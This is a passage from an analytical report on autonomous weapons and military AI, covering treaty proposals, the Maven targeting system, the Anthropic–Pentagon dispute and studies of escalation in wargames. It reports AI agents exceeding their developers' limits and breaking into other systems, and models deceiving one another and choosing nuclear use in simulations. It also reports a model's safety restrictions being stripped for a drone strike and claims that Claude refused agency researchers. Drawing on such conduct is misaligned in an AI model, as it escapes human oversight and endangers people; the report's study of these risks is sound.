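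Opponents can answer that some lawful targets look civilian. Russian and Ukrainian troops move supplies in ordinary vans, and a van full of ammunition is a lawful target. This is correct, but it hardly helps the case for autonomy, because software is most likely to kill the wrong people when it attacks vans, and a pilot can still attack the ones carrying ammunition.

Limiting the area where a system operates can make its alarms more reliable by raising the base rate of targets. The table uses the same detector as before, with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The numbers of vehicles are invented.

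| Search area | Military vehicles | Other vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district | 5 | 995 | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32 percent |
| Around a known depot | 4 | 46 | 3.8 | 0.46 | 89 percent |
| Around the depot, for 2.5 hours | 4 | 96 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 80 percent |

In the last row, 20 civilian vehicles an hour drive past the depot while the munition waits, so a long search cancels part of the benefit of the smaller area. The officer's knowledge of the place also becomes older. Shrinking the area at random would help much less. If a commander cut the district in half, about half of the targets and half of the other vehicles would remain, and two in three alarms would still be false.

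Armies that buy loitering munitions object to a treaty limit on search area because the weapon's purpose is to search, and an enemy who moves missile launchers every hour won't stay inside a small area. Any single figure would also be arbitrary, because ten square kilometres of desert may contain nobody while one city block may contain thousands of people. Requiring commanders to justify the area and time for each mission would suit the law better, though such a rule would be easier to evade.

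### A ban on weapons aimed at people

The ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which is the task machines are least suited to. Software would have to assess cases like the man with the shovel and detect when a soldier is wounded or surrendering. Such a soldier becomes an unlawful target within seconds, although he looks much the same to a camera.

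A ban on autonomous attacks that target people would have prohibited the "Terminator mode" attack that Kokhanovskyy described, since the quadcopters reportedly went after soldiers. It would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia strike, because the software targeted tanks of gas rather than the three people who died. Nor would it prohibit targeting a truck with twelve people inside. Supporters therefore want other limits as well.

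Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people point out that enemy infantry are lawful targets, and that a state short of soldiers has good reason to use machines to defend a trench line. Russia argues more generally that existing law is enough. The infantry argument has some force on an empty stretch of front, but it weakens as more civilians might enter the area, and no sensor on a cheap drone can detect when that risk changes.

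The ban would be hard to verify. Finding code that recognizes people would not prove a violation, because a drone needs the same code to avoid them. An inspector would have to find out what the software does after it recognizes someone.

### A duty to keep human approval

A rule requiring a person to approve every target would ban the V2U, if Ukrainian analysts describe it correctly. Most Ukrainian drones already meet that requirement. The rule would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because a person approved that shot. A minimum decision time would reduce haste but would not correct a misleading screen.

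A rule that a human must approve the target would still let a weapon guide itself to that target after jamming cuts its link, so jamming, the usual objection, is a weaker one than it sounds. It applies more strongly to a rule requiring human control until impact, which would prohibit such guidance. An approval rule would mainly restrict drones that must find new targets beyond radio range and missile defences that have only seconds to respond. Most proposals would have to exempt missile defences, as the US Directive exempts them from senior review.

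States also disagree about what the agreed words require. Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't mean constant direct control at every phase. In its view, the text also allows autonomous functions within limits that a person authorized beforehand. If those limits can be as wide as a city, Türkiye's reading comes close to Russia's position.

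### Checking rules that depend on software

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot find out who chooses a drone's targets by counting drones. They would need to read the software, and perhaps the training data, for every model of drone, and do so again after every update. Türkiye stated that nothing in the September text should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Few armed forces would share either voluntarily, because an enemy who obtained them could learn how to deceive the weapon.

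Some limits leave physical traces. A quadcopter whose battery lasts ten minutes can't search for two hours. A drone with no receiver can't take an order to stop, and investigators can tell from wreckage that the receiver was missing, as they did with the V2U. A treaty could therefore require every weapon that selects its own targets to carry a working radio link. That would be fairly easy to check but only moderately useful, since jamming can block the link and an army can decide not to use it.

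Wreckage can also reveal the software, as it did with the Molniya drones, but Russia can easily encrypt the software in the next ones. A duty to record what the weapon detected and why it attacked would be more dependable, if the records survived and the army handed them over. Negotiators called this "traceability", one of the terms dropped in September.

At the preparatory meeting, the United States and India suggested that states exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons. This might spread good practice and show where states interpret the same word differently, but a state that wanted to cheat would leave things out.

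A ban can work without inspectors. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and no army is known to have regularly used such lasers since. But armies gave up little by accepting the ban, because they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Autonomy is much harder to give up while jamming is widespread, especially for a government that suspects its enemy of cheating.

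## What changes when general-purpose AI enters the same forces?

Even before human-level AI has arrived, general-purpose models are part of the software that military staffs use to find targets and plan strikes, while the weapons themselves have stayed narrow. In the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a language model helped to propose and rank targets for ordinary bombs and missiles.

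### A language model inside Maven

The model was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic and used inside the Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as recognition software for drone footage, the kind of narrow AI that later performed poorly in snow and jungle. The data company Palantir then built a wider platform around it.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer vision still does the first step, finding possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video and drawing a yellow box around each. Maven puts these on a map with other intelligence, which at US Central Command came from 179 sources in 2024. An officer can pick a detection, compare the distance, time and fuel for each aircraft or missile that could hit it, and order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to do this with eight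 or nine separate systems.

Claude came later, after Palantir and Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to bring it to classified networks. It lets officers question the system in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop plans. Staff also used them to prepare one-page reports for their superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which cites a BBC investigation. Much of the public description comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, so it is unclear how closely it matches daily use.

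It is much harder for an analyst to check a paragraph about what an Iranian commander intends than to check a yellow box against the picture, and a fluent paragraph can hide how little evidence supports it. Language models have therefore brought software closer to the part of targeting that Goldfarb and Lindsay called judgment, although people still formally make the decision.

### From under 100 targets a day to 5,000

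According to the best-known figures on Maven's speed, reported in Steckler, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude was added. All three come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's vision models. CSIS cites the same tenfold and fivefold gains, attributing them to an unnamed official in Manson's book. So this is one person's account, from an agency with an interest in the program's success.

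The table shows what these rates would mean if staff worked around the clock. The last column assumes that one person checks each target for ten minutes and works an eight-hour shift.

| | Targets a day | Average time between targets | People needed for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before computer vision | Under 100 | Over 14 minutes | About 2 |
| With computer vision | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 21 |
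| With computer vision and Claude | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 104 |
| Targets struck in Iran, average of the first 38 days | 342 | 4 minutes | 7 |

At 5,000 targets a day, a new target comes up about every 17 seconds, but each check can take longer than that because many people can work at once. If the army assigned about 100 people to checking, they could spend ten minutes on each target. However, much of Maven's appeal is that it needs so few people.

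US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 7 percent of what Maven could supposedly have processed. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Something other than target processing must have limited the pace of strikes, presumably the supply of aircraft, munitions and targets worth hitting.

The first day was different, with more than 1,000 targets struck. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson was more careful, telling Hendrix that AI wasn't necessarily the reason for the number. The planners also had time to prepare. Before the war, Maven and Claude had proposed hundreds of targets, with coordinates and a ranking by importance, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. With enough people and weeks, a staff could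 have drawn up such a list by hand.

There is better evidence that Maven saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those exercises took place before Claude was added to the system, so the saving came from computer vision, shared data and twenty years of other improvements in computing. No comparable test of what the language model added is public.

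### Accuracy and results in Iran

None of these figures measures accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without a loss of rigour, but gives no error rate, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed in Iran. Speed makes the error rate more important. If one target in 100 is wrong, a staff that processes 100 targets a day makes one mistake a day, and a staff that processes 5,000 makes 50. The faster staff would need an error rate of one in 5,000 to make only one mistake a day.

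The war's worst known strike on civilians shows how a targeting mistake can occur before any AI is involved. A US Tomahawk missile probably hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which relays US reporting, says a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had been separate from the neighboring military site since about 2017, and its wall murals were visible in satellite pictures.

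It isn't publicly known whether Maven or Claude handled that target. If they did, they would have used the old coordinates, as a human planner would have. A system that compared all its sources might have noticed the murals. But staff under pressure to produce hundreds of targets a day have less time to check whether a ten-year-old record is still accurate.

An investigation of Maven's early use weakly supports the same conclusion. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US introduced AI to its targeting there, and found no evidence that the AI reduced that harm. But the US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could explain the rise by itself. That version of Maven had no language model either.

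The strikes have not won the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, thought that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Steckler compares the campaign with the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of sorties was also a poor measure of success. It would be unfair to blame Maven for a strategy that people chose, but the number of targets does not prove that AI has transformed war.

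### Anthropic's two exceptions

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic the day before the war, when it was about to use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. During a renegotiation, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use".

Anthropic's chief executive explained his refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the oversight needed to replace soldiers' judgment did not exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

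His argument about surveillance was more about the law than the technology. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not rule out this kind of surveillance.

The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate operations. The democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a software company. The Pentagon also had a practical concern that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during a battle. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence that Claude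 had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon a possible operation would break its terms. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, which is hard to reconcile with that evidence unless the operation was only hypothetical.

Events later in the year supported Amodei's point about reliability. During security tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the limits their developers had set and broke into other organisations' systems. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) connects these incidents with autonomous drones. They are good evidence against giving a general-purpose agent control of weapons, but they provide little evidence about a guidance module, which has no tools and cannot plan.

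Anthropic's line is harder to defend where it accepted Claude's role in proposing and ranking targets, because an unreliable answer there can also kill people. The distinction depends on a person checking the answer, and that check is much weaker if automation bias or a target quota reduces it to a few seconds.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within a day or so of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Two of these are close to Anthropic's exceptions.

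The contract is less restrictive than the list. It allows all lawful purposes, and it bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's Directive does not require a human in the loop, so this clause alone may forbid very little. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, which protects the contract against later changes but doesn't add a requirement for human control.

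OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon uses it through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its link, but the argument is less convincing for a model in a data centre that sends orders to many drones while the links still work.

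On 2 March, after complaints about surveillance, the two sides added wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from companies. In July OpenAI published principles that kept its three limits and supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the limits as still in place on 26 November.

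### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. Amodei had pointed out that the government was also threatening to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results under different laws.

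In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government's supply chain designation of Anthropic was "illegal and baseless". She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

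On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into its model. Other companies do too, and OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safety filters, so the Pentagon could perhaps use the same reasoning against them.

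On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

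The Pentagon confirmed on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, more than seven months after the order and over a month after its own deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people who said Claude had supported operations against Iran until the week before. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the rushed move to military versions of other companies' models. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI have signed agreements for classified work. President Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon's announcement, so relations may be improving, but there is no public sign that Claude is returning to Maven.

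The dispute was more about future weapons than existing ones. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, its two exceptions had not hindered the armed forces' use of Claude. Neither court decided whether a language model is reliable enough to choose whom to kill.

### Language models that direct drones

Engineers have shown that language models can direct drones, although Steckler finds that systems that combine images with reasoning in language are still used mostly in simulations and demonstrations. In 2023, Microsoft researchers had ChatGPT turn plain English instructions into code that flew a real drone. People gave the model a list of commands it could use and checked its code before the drone flew.

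UAV-VLA, a system published in 2025, turns a written request and a satellite picture into a flight plan. One model finds the objects mentioned in the request, and another writes the route. Its routes differed in length from the comparison routes by 22 percent, and it misplaced objects by an average of 34 metres. That accuracy would be tolerable for a survey flight over farmland but far too low for an attack in a town.

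Wired reported the clearest military demonstration in February 2026. At a base in California, the US start-up Scout AI gave a large model a written order to destroy a blue truck near an airfield. The model sent instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and two drones, and one of the drones found the truck and blew it up. The attack would probably count as semi-autonomous under the US Directive because a person had specified the truck. If the order had been to destroy any enemy truck near the airfield, the same software would have chosen the target.

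Scout AI reportedly built its system on a freely available model and removed the model's restrictions. An army that can do the same doesn't need permission from Anthropic or OpenAI. The limits these companies set therefore matter most while the best models are much better than the free ones.

One successful demonstration gives almost no information about reliability. A system that fails 95 percent of the time still succeeds, on average, once in 20 attempts, and companies rarely show reporters their failed tests. The blue truck was also alone on a test range, where nobody was jamming the links between the models or painting the truck another colour.

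For now, the limits of small onboard computers favour using a large model on the ground to interpret the commander's order and narrow software on each drone to fly and aim. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered prizes worth up to $100 million for software that turns spoken or written orders into commands for groups of drones. If this works, general-purpose AI will enter combat by directing drones that could be much the same as those in use today.

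### Language models in wargames

A model that helps officers plan could influence decisions about escalation as well as targets. Several researchers have tested this by having models play out crises. In a 2026 study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the 21 games. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the violence. They also tried to deceive each other, and GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under a deadline.

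These results don't show that the models are more warlike than people, since no people played the same game. The models may also have treated it as just a game, in which nuclear weapons were on the list of moves, no one could die, and a cautious player risked losing territory.

Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) used short questions instead of games. They gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts and found large differences in how readily the models recommended escalation. The choice of supplier could therefore change the advice a military staff receives. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone compared the new models' advice with Claude's.

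*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, provides the best comparison of language models with people. They ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models simulate the same teams. Many of the models' moves matched the experts', but others differed significantly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their moves, which suggests that the simulated debate had little effect on the decision.

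An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, put copies of one model at a time in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated at least sometimes, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions safely. The researchers suggested that models may learn from a literature that covers how wars begin more than how states avoid them.

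All of the models in the 2024 studies are now obsolete, but Payne's results make it difficult to argue that better models have solved the problem. None of the studies tested how language models are used in Maven, where an officer asks for options and can ignore the answer. The studies are a good reason not to let a model decide on escalation, but a weaker reason to bar officers from consulting one.

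### How long might the interim period last?

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median expert date of 2050. That date assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. A forecaster who held both views would see only a 40 percent chance of general AI by 2050:

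0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The definition also requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In this report, an AI that matched a capable person in most intellectual tasks would count as human-level, and it would presumably arrive sooner.

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects far faster progress. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI surpassing human researchers in 2027. The group's forecasters have since put their central estimates for such milestones in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They expect AI that can program to speed up AI research, so that the remaining abilities follow quickly. Many of the institute's experts doubt this. Nobody can settle the disagreement by looking at today's weapons, because their progress depends on batteries, cameras and radio links as much as on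 AI.

The interim period ends only when armed forces use human-level general AI, and that could take much longer in some places than others. Steckler notes that the US Army needed 12 years to replace its fitness test. Software on existing computers spreads much faster. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so the number doubled about every seven months.

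A planning staff might therefore have general AI within a year or two of its invention, while an infantry company might keep flying drones with narrow guidance for another decade. The interim period could end for headquarters in the early 2030s if the early forecasts are right and adoption is quick. It would last until the 2060s if the institute's median is right and the delay is like that of the fitness test.

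### Do today's weapons make later general AI safer?

The optimistic view is that armed forces are learning to control machines while the machines are still simple. They have seen recognition software fail in snow and crews misunderstand what a mode switch does. They have a Directive, test offices and, since September 2026, an agreed UN description of autonomous weapons. A force with this experience should be better prepared than one whose first autonomous system is a general AI.

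Military institutions have learned some lessons from narrow systems. The Maven team learned to retrain its models quickly, and the US Army restricted Patriot's automatic mode after 2003. But institutions can also forget. The Army hardly lengthened its crews' training, and the Pentagon has cut the office that oversees weapons tests. Many lessons may also not carry over to general-purpose AI. Knowing how to correct a detector for fog teaches an engineer little about an agent that searches for ways around a restriction. Limits on area, ammunition and time are more likely to remain useful, because they work even if nobody understands the software.

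The pessimistic view is that a misaligned general AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would have more power if it could command a million drones. This has not happened, and the danger depends heavily on how engineers connect the weapons. A fleet that takes its targets and software updates from one central system is much more exposed than a drone with no radio, which can't receive new orders in flight from a commander or a rogue program. Efforts to find a single dispatcher for many drones lead towards the centralized kind of fleet.

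Existing drones might make little difference to a very capable AI, which could presumably build or steal other weapons. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills most people by other means and uses drones only against the survivors. Existing drones are more likely to matter to an AI of roughly human ability, which would have to use whatever weapons it found.

A more familiar danger is that a small group of people could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to seize power by force, and that AI could remove this need. The Moscow coup of August 1991, for example, failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. OpenAI also warns in its principles for national security work that powerful AI in the hands of any government risks concentrating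 power.

Today's narrow drones are a poor replacement for loyal soldiers. Most drones in Ukraine still depend on a pilot, so a plotter with 10,000 such drones would need thousands of willing people. The need for so many people is a safeguard, but it weakens if one person can direct hundreds of drones, which armies short of soldiers are trying hard to achieve.

The evidence is better for habits of delegation. Experiments have found that people defer to machines, and the growth of Maven shows how quickly a staff can come to depend on one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said the slow removal of Claude showed that such tools "are not just plug and play". But the Pentagon did remove it, during a war and against the wishes of some users. The military can reverse its dependence on a model that does part of an analyst's work while other models and trained analysts remain, but this would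 be much harder if the analysts had left.

Rivalry between companies, as well as between states, is also well documented. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI reached an agreement almost immediately, and others followed. OpenAI kept limits of its own, so standards didn't collapse completely, but one company's refusal clearly can't keep general-purpose AI out of an armed force that wants it. A similar refusal over a future general AI would probably matter only if most of the leading companies joined it, or if Congress made the limit law.

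Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that military demand could make AI research more secret, as governments restrict publication and foreign collaboration to protect an advantage. Fewer people could then check work on making general AI safe. This is mostly a prediction based on fields such as nuclear physics, since much AI research is still public. But Maven's performance is already secret. After 13,000 strikes, no outsider can say how often it was wrong, and researchers don't have the records they would need to learn from its mistakes before more capable models take over its work.
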